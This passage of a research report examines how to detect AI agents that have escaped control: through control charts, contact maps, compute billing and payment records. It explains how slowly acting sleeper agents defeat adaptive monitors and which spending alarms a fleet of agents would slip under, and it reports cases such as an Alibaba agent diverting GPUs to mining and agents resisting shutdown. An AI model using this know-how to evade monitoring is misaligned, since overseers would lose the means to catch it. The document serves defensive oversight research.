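The choice of reference period matters more. A *fixed* chart sets its limits once, while an *adaptive* chart recalculates them from the most recent readings. Helm and colleagues compared the two by simulating five agents running on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini. The agents had to answer 50 questions. The correct answers to 40 never changed, and each of the other ten had a 4% chance of changing in every round. Each agent began with a share of the answers and learned the rest by asking the others. This learning alone repeatedly pushed readings past the fixed limits, although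 nothing had gone wrong. The adaptive limits, based on the latest 200 rounds, moved with the readings and produced few false alarms.

The researchers then made one agent a *sleeper*, which behaves normally until a set moment. From round 400 it began to answer some questions with a meaningless phrase, eventually three times out of four. When the change took ten rounds or fewer, the adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 rounds, the limits drifted with the readings and the chart raised few alarms, while the other agents' accuracy fell slowly and did not recover. A hundred repetitions, which used simple rules in place of the language model to save money, gave the same ordering. At k = 5, the slow change was almost indistinguishable from no attack.

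The reason is in step 4. Once the reference window contains only readings from after a lasting change, the changed state becomes the baseline. With a 200-round window, a sudden and permanent shift at round 400 can no longer be detected from round 600. Helm and colleagues prove that enough sleepers acting slowly enough can move an adaptively monitored system, up to some limit, while barely raising the alarm rate. A chart with a fixed baseline would catch them but would also flag honest learning. They conjecture that no monitor can avoid this trade-off against every adversary. The proof assumes that readings are independent and steady when nothing is wrong, which their own simulation contradicts, but the basic weakness does not depend on that assumption. An operator could keep an old baseline next to the moving one and have a person review the gap every few months, though this would mean explaining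 many harmless changes.

They also scaled the simulation up to 100,000 agents, again with rules in place of a model. In one set of runs, 100 of the agents (0.1%) were sleepers, and each agent was in contact with about 1,000 others. The phrase ended up in the memory of 57% of the remaining agents, and the chart raised fewer alarms than in matching runs without sleepers. Many of these comparisons rest on a handful of alarms. The result was clearer in runs with only 50 questions in circulation, where a single sleeper reached every other agent. In those runs, an alarm was 1.4 to 1.8 times as likely as in a clean network when the network had 1,000 agents or more. Such an alarm would give an investigator only slightly more reason to suspect an attack, and no indication of which agent to examine.

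### When no platform sits in the middle

The two methods need different kinds of access. A contact map needs persistent identifiers and records of who contacted whom, preferably from both parties. A control chart doesn't need contact records, but somebody must be able to question the agents repeatedly and get answers. Helm and colleagues say that outsiders can only watch agents on Moltbook, and expect this to severely limit detection.

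A marketplace or company platform can meet both needs, because every exchange passes through it and it can make cooperation a condition of entry. Reid and colleagues hold that open environments have no such platform between participants, so by default nobody can see every exchange or is responsible for securing cooperation. The proposal from Tomašev and colleagues confirms this point, because it assumes a market closed off from the open internet, a central directory that ties every agent to a legal owner, and logs that nobody can alter. An agent that had escaped its operator's control would have good reason to avoid such a market.

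Reid and colleagues mention alternatives, such as pooling data among volunteers and drawing statistical conclusions from partial visibility, and describe them all as early-stage. "No platform" is also a slight overstatement, because agents in the open still use code hosts, forums, cloud machines and model providers, and each operator sees some of them. The value of such a partial view is easy to miscalculate.

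### Seeing a fifth of the agents

Suppose an observer holds records for a random 20% of all agents. For any given pair, the observer has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of holding records for both agents and a 36% chance (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) of holding records for at least one. For a group of five, the chance of holding records for every member is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, which is about one group in 3,125. To hold complete records for half of all five-agent groups, the observer would need to cover 87% of agents.

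Part of a group is much easier to observe than the whole. The same observer would have at least one member of 67% of five-agent groups and at least two members of 26%. A single member looks like any other agent, but two whose actions appear coordinated may be enough to start an inquiry.

In practice, observers don't have random samples of agents. A platform sees the agents that use it, and agents that work together may well share an operator, host or model. Suppose five platforms each host a fifth of all agents and the observer is one of them.

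| How the five-agent groups are spread | At least one member visible | At least two visible | Whole group visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67% | 26% | 0.032% |
| Each group on a single platform | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One member on each platform | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In every row, the observer sees an average of one member per group, but what it can detect depends on how the groups are spread. If groups stay together, a single platform sees all the members of a fifth of them, 625 times as many complete groups as under random spread, and sees none of the rest. OpenAI's message board was an extreme case of this, with all the agents on one operator's server. If groups spread out evenly, every platform has one member of every group and none can recognise a group. Sharing records helps most here, because any two platforms that combined theirs would have two members of every group.

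The observer usually won't know which row applies, so it cannot reliably estimate the total number of groups from those it finds. Finding 20 complete groups would suggest a total of about 100 if each group stays on one platform, but about 62,500 if members are scattered across platforms at random.

### What happened when agents met in public

Moltbook is the largest natural test of such methods so far. It opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model act on its owner's behalf and remember earlier sessions. The forum reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) cites a later count of over 2.8 million.

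These figures are weak evidence of how many independent agents there were. The security company Wiz found that anyone could access the forum's database, and that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents, or 88 agents per person. According to reporting that Li cites, people could also post directly under any agent's name. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people getting around the forum's agent check to run spam campaigns, and says that even genuine agents follow personality files their owners wrote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that there were no human users in the interaction loop, but its findings on how agents influence one another may partly describe people.

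Li used timing to try to distinguish autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, every four hours or more on Moltbook, but a person can prompt one at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take half an hour, scores about 0.1, while one that posts five times in an hour and then once more two days later scores about 2. Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced.

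The data covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 accounts over fourteen days. Only 9,838 accounts had posted often enough to classify. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. Li also traced six themes that had alarmed or delighted the press, including secret languages and manifestos against humanity, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. The manifestos would have been the first thing to concern an observer watching Moltbook for loss of control. They made up 0.43% of posts before a security shutdown and 0.06% after it, which Li takes as a sign that they depended on human effort. But all six themes declined after the restart, including the "my human" posts that Li attributes to the forum's own suggestions, so a decline alone doesn't show that humans were behind a theme.

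The classification is also less certain than the percentages suggest. Li had no accounts of known status to test it on and relied mainly on the shutdown as a check, because the restart forced every owner to log in again. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of posting accounts had irregular timing, which Li attributes to human-operated accounts returning first. But over the first few days the autonomous share rose to 47.9%, from 9.2% before the shutdown, which Li attributes to scheduled agents resuming before their owners. These explanations contradict each other. Regular timing is weak evidence of autonomy in any case, since a person can schedule posts, and an agent that keeps to its schedule may be doing exactly what its owner wants.

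The clearest coordination on Moltbook came from four accounts that wrote 32% of the comments Li collected for the first part of the study, nearly all of them on 5 February. When several of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Any monitor for synchronised behaviour would have flagged them, and Li concludes that one person was running a script. The timing supports a script, but the texts were more varied than usual, which Li acknowledges is evidence against a single operator. An investigator could not have determined from the pattern alone whether a person or an agent had started it.

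Other studies suggest that agents start to behave alike without any plan to do so. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and converged on the norms of each community. A monitor would see that convergence as growing similarity between agents with different owners. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that agents on Moltbook had little sustained exchange, and that the platform resembled social media only on the surface.

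Li's contact map, which has 22,620 agents and 68,207 directed links, suggests the same. Only 1.09% of contacts were mutual, against 20–30% in typical human networks. But Li had just 11.6% of all comments from the period, and a mutual contact shows up only if both halves are in the sample. If the sample had been random, with one comment per contact, Li would have missed about eight in nine of the replies, and the true rate would be nearer 9%. The sample favoured busy threads, so the real error could be larger or smaller. In addition, 85.9% of first contacts came from an agent answering a new post that the forum had put in its feed. The map therefore largely reflects what Moltbook's software showed each agent, and an analyst looking for agents that had sought one another out would first have to account for that.

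## What can unexplained compute use reveal?

An agent that never contacts another agent does not appear on a contact map, but it still needs hardware to run its model. The model generates text in *tokens*, pieces often shorter than a word, and each token takes a large calculation on specialised chips (GPUs). An agent works in a loop, so these calculations continue for as long as it runs. The chips' owner meters their use and usually sends a bill. Compute use is unexplained when nobody responsible for the account can match it to work they authorised.

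Every agent needs *inference*, which means running the model itself. Many agents also use ordinary machines to carry out the model's decisions, such as hosting a website or processing files. An agent may use many of these machines or none, and the company that has the records of their use is often not the one that runs the model.

### Where the record ends up

Who could notice unexplained use depends, like access to the logs, on how the agent is set up. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish four set-ups.

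| Set-up | Where the model usually runs | Who could notice | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organisation's own agent in the cloud | At an inference provider | The organisation, from its bill and logs; the provider, from the account's usage | Almost nothing, unless someone exposes a dashboard or log by mistake |
| An agent inside a vendor's product | At a provider that the vendor pays | The vendor, across all its clients | The vendor's general security record and any published list of components |
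| An agent on a local machine that buys its reasoning | At an inference provider | The provider; whoever runs the local network | Connections to the provider, for anyone with access to that network |
| An agent on a local machine with an open-weight model | On the owner's hardware | The owner | Close to nothing |

When the agent is part of a vendor's product, the client may have no usage figures to check. Suppose a payroll vendor serves 300 equally active clients on fixed subscriptions. If one client's agent doubles its use, the client's bill stays the same and the vendor's bill rises by a third of 1%. The vendor could still find the change, but only if it records usage by client and someone looks at the figures.

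An agent that pays a provider to run its model puts little load on its own machine, so someone who checked that machine for unusual processor use would find nothing. The operating system's record of opened files would show more, and the agent cannot easily alter it. An agent that runs its model locally does put a heavy load on its machine, but the only bill that reflects this is the owner's electricity bill.

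### The argument for watching inference providers

Bollinger and colleagues consider connections to inference providers the best available sign of an agent that has escaped. The cybersecurity director who made this claim says that running a frontier model takes at least eight to sixteen GPUs, and 72 or more if the model is a *mixture of experts*, a design that holds many specialised parts in memory and uses a few at a time. Few organisations own that much hardware, so an agent that depends on a frontier model has to send its requests to one of a few companies. Each reasoning step then produces a connection to a known address, which the agent can't avoid by changing its pace or writing style.

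According to the study, this dependence is likely to grow because developers increasingly improve results by letting a model compute for longer on each problem. The study cites industry projections that inference would take up about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023.

A network operator can see that a machine contacted an inference provider, when, and roughly how much data passed, but encryption hides the content. The provider can see the customer's key and usually the text as well. The network operator's view is most useful for machines that normally never contact a provider. If the controller for a warehouse's door locks starts contacting one every few seconds, someone should find out why, but the same traffic from a programmer's laptop is probably normal.

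Many machines are now more like the laptop, and the researchers acknowledge that this weakens their case. Ordinary software development produces so much traffic to the providers that volume alone is not a reliable signal, and only unusual scale or timing stands out. Automated alarms for unusual behaviour also have a poor record. A security engineer told the researchers that, after years of attempts, "we never really succeeded at that", and that hand-written descriptions of known threats had worked better. Those descriptions may not help much with agents, because agents increasingly write their own set-up for each job, which leaves no common feature to describe.

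The growth of ordinary agent activity makes this harder. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers the security company's customers from July 2025 to June 2026, found that AI agents triggered leads for its analysts at 2.5 times the rate of people. CrowdStrike (2026) says in its summary that the increase makes malicious activity harder to tell from expected behaviour.

### When the model needs no provider

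An agent that runs on an open-weight model doesn't need an inference provider, so the argument depends on how capable such models are and what hardware they need. Some of the study's interviewees were not worried. One software engineer called the models that run on consumer machines costing under $5,000 "really not that smart". The engineer also expected rising hardware prices to push advanced AI further towards the large providers, and said memory prices had tripled between 2024 and early 2026.

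That assessment dates from the first half of 2026 and covers only cheap machines. An open-weight model too large for a laptop can run on rented GPUs. The operator then has an account with a cloud host instead of an inference provider. The host can see that a customer has rented eight or sixteen expensive chips and kept them busy, so it is the company best placed to notice. But it has less evidence than an inference provider would, because it normally sees the load on a machine and not the text the model produces.

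There is also evidence that people now take open-weight models seriously as a source of attacks. Hugging Face considered such a model a possible source of the July break-in. The security company Sysdig has studied an attack tool that relied on a language model, and addresses its advice to organisations that run models on their own infrastructure. Bollinger and colleagues cite a survey of 8,608 Hugging Face repositories of models modified to remove safety training. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals, and the repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads. The download count shows how available these models are, but not how many are running or how many of those are agents.

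Watching inference providers is therefore a good way to look for agents that need the best models. It is less useful for agents that can do their tasks with somewhat weaker models, and each new open-weight release increases the number of tasks those models can do.

### Two hundred agents at $75 a day

Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could produce 5 million output tokens a day for about $75, or $15 per million tokens. That output averages about 58 tokens per second, which implies that the agent hardly ever stops.

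Suppose 200 such agents are running without anyone's authorisation, spread evenly over five inference providers. Each agent has its own account and spends $75 a day, so each provider receives $3,000 a day from 40 agents, and all 200 together cost $15,000 a day. Suppose also that each provider has 100,000 accounts that bring in $10 million a day, and that 30,000 of the ordinary accounts spend more than $50 a day. Different alarm rules would then give very different results.

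| Alarm rule | Would it catch the 200 agents? | What else would set it off? |
|---|---|---|
| An account spends over $1,000 in a day | No | Runaway loops, large thefts, big customers |
| An account spends over $50 in a day | Yes | 30,000 ordinary accounts at each provider |
| An account spends ten times its usual amount | Only on established accounts with small bills | New projects and product launches |
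| A provider's total income rises by 1% | No | A busy day |
| An account produces text day and night at a steady rate | Yes, unless the agents pause | Overnight data processing, round-the-clock customer service |
| Many accounts send the same opening instructions | Yes, if the agents share them | Every customer who uses the same popular agent program |

The $50 rule catches every agent, but only about one in 750 of the accounts it flags at each provider would belong to the group. Combining all five providers' income totals would not help either, because the agents would account for 0.03% of the combined income, the same share as at one provider.

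Links between accounts are more promising than spending. If a provider found 40 recently opened accounts that all used the same unfamiliar instructions and wrote nearly 5 million tokens a day without a break, it would have good reason to investigate. In Sysdig's case, the attack tool sent its full instructions to the model with every request, which let Sysdig reconstruct the tool's entire design. Providers could also exchange short codes computed from such instructions, which would reveal all 200 accounts without anyone sharing customers' text. Identity checks on customers would be another way to link accounts. Neither method would work well if the agents all ran a popular program under its standard instructions, or if the accounts belonged to businesses that had switched off logging.

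The dollar figures are also based on a June 2026 price of $15 per million tokens, and providers charge very different amounts for different models. At $3 per million tokens, the same agents would cost $15 each, $600 per provider and $3,000 in all, and the $50 rule would no longer catch any of them. A threshold of 4 million output tokens a day would catch them at either price, so providers that want to detect this kind of activity should count tokens instead of dollars.

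The $75 also excludes the cost of what the agent reads, which can be more than the cost of what it writes. An agent usually sends its instructions and recent history back to the model at every step. If it writes 500 tokens per step and rereads 20,000, it uses 200 million input tokens a day. At an assumed discount price of 50 cents per million for text the model has already processed, this would add $100 and bring the daily cost per agent to $175. The group would then cost $35,000 a day. Each provider would receive $7,000, still well under a tenth of 1% of its income in the example.

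### Who noticed in real cases

The clearest reported case of agents taking computing power for an unauthorised purpose comes from Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), an Alibaba team's paper on an agent model called ROME, reports that the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining and some like attempts to reach internal systems. The team suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own training records. The violations coincided with episodes in which the agent was running tools and code, and the model's logs contained the commands that had started the traffic. The agent had diverted GPUs to mining and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside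 machine, although no prompt had asked for either.

Firewall alerts revealed the mining before anyone examining the training results or the costs noticed it. Mining can be easy to miss on training servers because engineers expect them to be busy, and it need not make a busy server look busier. The team could not identify the cause from the firewall alerts alone, and its first explanation was wrong. It found the cause only after comparing the firewall records with the training logs. The same corporate group owned the firewall and the logs. If a smaller developer had rented its servers from a cloud host, the comparison would have required records from two companies.

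The team considers the mining a side effect of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results. The match in timing makes a separate intruder unlikely, but something the agent read or installed during its tasks could still have led it to mine for someone else. The team does not report who would have received the coins, which could have helped settle the question, or how much GPU time the agent diverted.

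In other cases the bill was the first sign. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes an operator who gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a network that hobbyists run for experiments. The agent rented five powerful servers and other services, then repeated the set-up several times. The operator found out a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. DN42 community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

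This was a failure of oversight and only barely a loss of control. The operator had allowed the agent to rent anything, and nothing suggests the agent would have resisted being stopped. AWS had a record of every server within minutes of its launch but had no reason to think the customer didn't want them. The operator, who knew what the job was worth, wasn't checking that record.

In a faster failure reported by the security consultancy Mandiant, a company's accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 requests in less than an hour, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. The requests cost about $50,000, or a little over $3 each, and disrupted live business transactions. Help Net Security does not say who noticed the problem, but the disrupted transactions could have alerted staff before any bill did.

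These cases are unlike the 200 agents. The accounting agent spent money at about 16,000 times the rate of an agent that costs $75 a day, and the DN42 agent at about 87 times that rate. A spending alarm suits failures of this size if it goes off in time. InfoQ reports that AWS billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, so the accounting agent's loop could have ended long before an alarm based on such data went off. The provider's activity log records a new server or a request to a model within minutes, so it is much better for catching an agent that spends quickly. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) recommends a related alarm for sudden jumps in the ratio between the tokens a system reads and writes. An agent that works steadily at a modest cost from its first day would not set off any of these alarms.

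### Theft as the more likely explanation

Most of the patterns above also occur when a criminal uses stolen cloud credentials to access a victim's paid AI models, which Sysdig named *LLMjacking* in May 2024. InfoQ describes a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its servers and ran up $14,000 in one day on Anthropic's Claude models. The agency, like the DN42 operator, found out from the charge. An escaped agent using the same keys could have looked identical in the account's records.

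Stealing access to a language model is profitable because the thief doesn't need any equipment. The thief can sell the access to customers immediately, while someone who steals a key to mine cryptocurrency has to set up machines and wait for them to earn something.

CrowdStrike's report describes a criminal who used a stolen cloud identity in May 2026 to send nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes, about 1,700 a second, before the service's automatic limits slowed the traffic. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, adds that many of the requests appeared to come from the thief's own customers, whose traffic passed through the victim's account. CrowdStrike did not report the final bill.

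CrowdStrike also reports that criminal activity aimed at cloud systems rose by 171% over its reporting period, a figure that includes theft of passwords and digital money as well as AI access. According to Shivam, the same report found that techniques for gaining access to AI models made up 16% of the AI-related attack techniques CrowdStrike observed. Among the techniques intended to cause direct damage, the most common was *cost harvesting*, which means deliberately running up the victim's AI bill. All these figures come from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks and sees mainly its own customers. They measure how attacks are distributed and how fast they are growing, but not what share of unexplained AI use is due to theft.

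Even so, theft is a much better first guess than an escaped agent. Security companies see theft often enough to track its growth, whereas Alibaba's is the only case here in which an agent took computing power for a purpose unrelated to its task. The Alibaba team first suspected an ordinary security problem, which was reasonable given what it knew that morning.

The requests themselves can help distinguish the two. In the May case, they varied in length and went to several models in several regions, as one would expect if many strangers were sharing one account. An agent working on its own task would more likely send the same instructions repeatedly, with a history that grows with each step. Speed is another clue, because a thief has reason to use a key quickly, before the owner cancels it, while an agent that needs to keep running would do better to use it slowly. Both clues are weak, because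 a thief can also run a single agent, and a group of agents can produce varied requests.

Resale also weakens the case for watching network traffic. The thief's customers connect to the thief's service, which passes their requests on to the provider. The operator of a customer's network would see a connection to an unfamiliar website, not to an inference provider. An agent that bought inference from such a reseller would be equally hard to spot. The provider would still receive every request, but the requests would appear to come from a victim who knew nothing about them.

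Proof of theft does not rule out loss of control either, because an agent can be the thief, as OpenAI's agents were in July. A company that discovers someone else has used its key can cancel the key without knowing who used it. To tell whether the user was a person or an agent, an investigator would need the text of the requests, which the provider may have, and a way to trace their source.

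## What can unexplained payments reveal?

An agent that doesn't steal its computing power has to pay for it, and at least two parties have a record of each payment. These records exist to settle who owes money to whom, and many don't show whether a person or a program decided to pay.

### One purchase on three routes

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) divides an agent's payment into four stages: intent, authorisation, payment and fulfilment. Different parties may handle the stages at different times, so the company that knows what the buyer wanted may not be the one that moved the money.

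Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a kettle for at most $40. The agent could pay through a card network's scheme for agents. Visa requires the company behind the agent to register, and records its type as an AI agent. Visa then issues a *payment token*, a number that stands in for the buyer's card and is unrelated to the tokens a model generates. The buyer approves the purchase with a passkey, a login stored on their phone or computer, and the agent collects the credentials and pays the shop. Mastercard (2025) says that its Agent Pay scheme, which is meant to let shops and issuers (the banks that supply cards) recognise agents' purchases, also requires registration. Visa's guide for developers covers registration in depth but doesn't specify which registration details reach the issuer.

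In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, payments go through the merchant. The buyer saves a card in ChatGPT. OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment processor and limits their use to that merchant, one checkout session, a maximum amount and a set time. The processor returns a single-use token, which OpenAI passes to the merchant. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the merchant and its processor then handle the payment like any other. They know that the order came through ChatGPT, but the buyer's bank may see only an ordinary online purchase. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a similar token, which refers to a card stored in the agent's Stripe account without revealing the card number.

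*The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) explains that cards don't suit very small purchases, because a fixed fee of about 30 cents makes it pointless for the agent to buy a one-cent price comparison. The x402 protocol avoids this fee by using *stablecoins*, digital coins meant to hold the value of a dollar. The agent requests the data, and the website replies with a price and the web's long-unused code 402, "payment required". The agent signs an authorisation, and a company called a *facilitator* submits it to a public ledger, usually paying the network's fee. The website then releases the data.

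The ledger shows two wallet addresses, an amount and a time. It doesn't show what the payment was for, who controls either wallet or whether an agent was involved. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that the request and the reply never reach the ledger, so an x402 payment looks the same there as any other authorised transfer of the same coin.

| Who keeps a record | Card network's agent scheme | Merchant protocol | x402 |
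|---|---|---|---|
| Company behind the agent | The buyer's approved instruction | The conversation, the card and the spending limit | The request, the price and the signature, if it logs them |
| Merchant | The order and the payment | The full checkout and a single-use token | The request it answered and the payment |
| Card network | The registered agent, merchant and amount | Merchant and amount | Nothing |
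| Issuer | Merchant and amount; an agent marker, if the network passes one on | Merchant and amount | Nothing |
| Exchange that sold the coins | Nothing | Nothing | The buyer's account and the first wallet the coins went to |
| Public ledger | Nothing | Nothing | Two addresses, amount, time and facilitator |
| Does the payment record show that an agent acted? | Yes, at the network | At the processor and merchant, perhaps not at the bank | No |

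The card routes also identify only agents that take part in them. An agent with a stolen card number could enter it on an ordinary checkout page, and the payment would carry no agent marker.

### When a payment counts as unexplained

A payment is *unexplained* if no accountable person authorised it, or if no party to it can say what it is for. An accountable person is an identified person or company that is responsible for the account and could have refused the payment.

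The two conditions detect different failures. When a thief uses a stolen card, nobody accountable authorised the payment, but the thief knows what it was for. When a company gives its agent $500 a month to spend, somebody authorised the payments, but perhaps nobody can say why $38 went to an unfamiliar data seller. A single-use payment token helps only with authorisation, because it shows that someone approved a limit, not that they wanted what the agent bought.

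It can also be unclear who is accountable. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent-run commerce, notes that the rules on identifying customers and preventing money laundering assume a human account holder. If an agent controls a wallet, the customer might be whoever deployed the agent or whoever provides its model. Under one definition in the survey, the duty falls on the company that runs the infrastructure, for every agent on its platform. That company would be answerable but might not know what each agent is doing. An agent that holds the key to its own wallet may not need a platform.

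Under this definition, someone has to ask the parties about a flow before calling it unexplained. An outsider cannot explain most payments on a public ledger, but usually only because they are private.

### Three patterns with ordinary explanations

One possible sign is an account that earns money and spends it only on compute. A self-funding agent would look like this, but so would a one-person translation service that keeps its automated business in a separate wallet, or a criminal who sells spam tools and rents servers to run them. Tracking where the profit goes may help. An owner, honest or not, will usually take money out eventually, so an account that accumulates earnings for years without anyone withdrawing them would be odd. For the first few months, though, a business that reinvests everything would look the same.

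Another pattern is many small payments to hosting firms. An agent that kept copies of itself on thirty hosts at $5 a month each would spend $150 a month, and each host would see one very small customer. A web designer who rents a server for each client would make the same pattern of payments. Thieves also make small payments to find out which stolen card numbers still work, a practice called *card testing*, which OpenAI gives as its example of a risk warning that can accompany a payment. A card issuer could tell some of these cases apart, because a card tester tends to try many cards briefly, while the designer pays with the same card every month. But the agent's payments could look like the designer's. If the agent paid from thirty wallets, an observer would first have to find something that linked them, such as a shared source of funds.

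The last pattern is money that circles between agents' wallets. A platform that manages wallets for its customers' agents may fund them all from one central account and collect their payments in another. Someone who wants a service to look popular can do the same with their own wallets, a practice called *wash trading*. Agents that had escaped control might also pass money among themselves. But this is the only one of the three patterns that researchers have measured at scale, and they found mostly inflated statistics.

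### What the public ledger shows

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines x402 payments on Base, a blockchain set up by the exchange Coinbase. It counts 136.7 million payments between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total and about 32 cents each on average. It also counts 49.5 million payments worth $9.0 million on another blockchain, Solana, where the data allow only an upper limit.

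The usual signs of fake trading are also normal for honest agents, which pay automatically, at regular intervals, in tiny identical amounts and from wallets that share a funder. This was the researchers' main problem, so they relied mainly on whether money reached anyone outside the payer's group. They grouped wallets that had the same unusual funder, or addresses too similar to be a coincidence, and then followed the money into and out of each group. A platform has good reason to fund many wallets from one account, but when the receiving wallet also sends its income back to that account, the money has gone in a circle.

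| Category | Share of payments | Share of value | What the ledger establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | 54.08% | A wallet paid itself, or no money left the group |
| Internal | 63.78% | 16.82% | Payer and recipient belong to one linked group, but some money left it |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | 29.09% | The money reached a wallet outside any group the researchers identified |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within the same two seconds. The largest internal group had 337 wallets that had each received $40 or $50 from the same funder. They made 31.6 million payments to one wallet, which returned to the funder 98.34% of the $415,765 it received.

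Only the 21.20% is proven to be artificial. In one summary, Ling and colleagues describe the fictitious and internal payments together, 84.98% of the total, as operators paying among their own addresses, but by their own definition an internal group could be a platform with real customers. Leaving out groups with only one kind of evidence against them could reduce the combined share to as low as 72.38%. The unattributed payments may not be genuine either. A statistical model classified 87.82% of the wallets behind them as behaving like fakes, but it was trained on human labels, and the researchers warn that people may mistake normal agent behaviour for fakery.

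The likely motive was to inflate the number of payments, which public rankings use to order services. Facilitators covered the network fees, so an extra payment cost almost nothing. The researchers estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments would have been about $356,000. The largest lasting fall in payments began on 1 January 2026, the day the main facilitator started charging, although some of the big groups were also winding down that month.

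Activity in 2026 was much lower. Ling and colleagues counted 25.3 million payments from January to 23 June, about 145,500 a day and less than a fifth of the total. On 9 June the daily count jumped by about 395,000 when one wallet began paying another. The ledger doesn't show whether this was a new service, a script or an unsupervised agent.

### Why the totals disagree

Published totals vary enormously, mainly because they count different things. In Ling and colleagues' data, counting every transfer in the coin by any wallet that ever relayed such a payment gives $42.3 billion. Counting only transfers of the type that x402 uses gives $772 million, and restricting those to known facilitators gives the $44.1 million. Of this, $187,861 can be shown to have gone from outside a seller's own group to a service listed in the main x402 catalogue. Ling and colleagues estimate the independent economy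 at between that figure and $20.3 million.

Companies' figures vary just as widely. The data firm Artemis put x402 volume at $1.19 million in May 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, counted $2.59 billion in August 2026, 90% of it on the Arbitrum blockchain. But it notes that deposits at trading venues and transfers between blockchains look the same as payments in its data. A figure in the billions is therefore poor evidence of how much agents spend.

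Artemis also estimates what share of payments are artificial. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports an average of 63.94% between 9 November 2025 and 7 February 2026. Another Four Pillars article, also based on Artemis data, describes a fall from around 90% in the early days to between 20% and 30%. A fall would fit the disappearance of the three self-paying wallets. However, Artemis keeps its detection rules secret so that projects cannot evade them, so outsiders cannot check either figure.

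### Where a runaway agent would appear

Ling and colleagues looked for fake commerce, but an agent that had escaped control could leave almost the opposite trace. If it bought computing power from a real seller, its money would leave its own group of wallets. The payment would count as unattributed, and if the seller was in the catalogue, it would be included in the $187,861 that is the best evidence of genuine demand.

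The timing of payments might help a little. The researchers measured how strongly each payer's activity followed a daily rhythm, with 0 meaning a constant rate around the clock. Typical customers of advertised services scored 0.79 and the fictitious payers 0.08. A customer that paid a real hosting service at a constant rate day and night would therefore stand out. As with the accounts on Moltbook, though, a constant rate would not show that anyone had lost control.

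There is little evidence about agents' payments. Ling and colleagues describe x402 as the only agent payment protocol that outsiders can observe on a public ledger at this scale, so there is no comparable study of agents' card payments, whose records belong to banks, networks and processors. Bollinger and colleagues call the literature on agents' financial capabilities limited and say financial traces need dedicated research. One of their interviewees, a specialist in satellite and map data, thought agents might use blockchains for payments but warned that analysts risk overestimating what such records reveal about any particular agent.

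An agent may also never pay for anything. Bollinger and colleagues point out that it could break into existing infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents did, or misuse computing power it already has, as Alibaba's did.

The clearest cases of lost control were not discovered through payments. Hugging Face's security monitoring detected the intruders in July, Anthropic found its cases by reviewing old test runs, and a firewall flagged the mining at Alibaba. The closest example is the agent that scanned the DN42 hobby network. The agent's operator learned of the problem from a card charge, but that charge was unexplained only in a weak sense, because the operator had put no limits on what the agent could rent. Payments may have revealed other cases, but the public might never hear of them because banks report suspicious activity to the authorities in confidence.

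## How are persistent unattended agents found, and when do they indicate loss of control?

Some agents are found because someone notices that they are still running, without an odd bill or payment to reveal them. Finding an unattended agent does not show that anybody has lost control of it, because there are at least four reasons why nobody might be in charge.

| Kind of agent | Why nobody is in charge | Observation that would identify it |
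|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | The operator still exists but has lost track of the agent | Someone with authority over the account turns up, and the agent stops when that person switches it off |
| Orphaned | The owner has died, closed down or lost the keys | A death record, company register or report of lost keys, and nobody else who can use the owner's controls |
| Ownerless by design | Someone built the agent to run without an operator | Code or a public statement from before the launch that shows the builder meant to give up control |
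| Shutdown-resistant | The operator tried to stop the agent and failed | A dated attempt to stop it, followed by steps the agent itself took to keep running |

Only a shutdown-resistant agent shows loss of control just by existing. The operator of a forgotten agent can still stop it once reminded. Nobody can correct an orphaned agent, but it may still be doing what its late owner authorised, so it meets only half of the definition of loss of control until its behaviour changes. The builder of an ownerless agent did not lose control but gave it up deliberately, perhaps recklessly.

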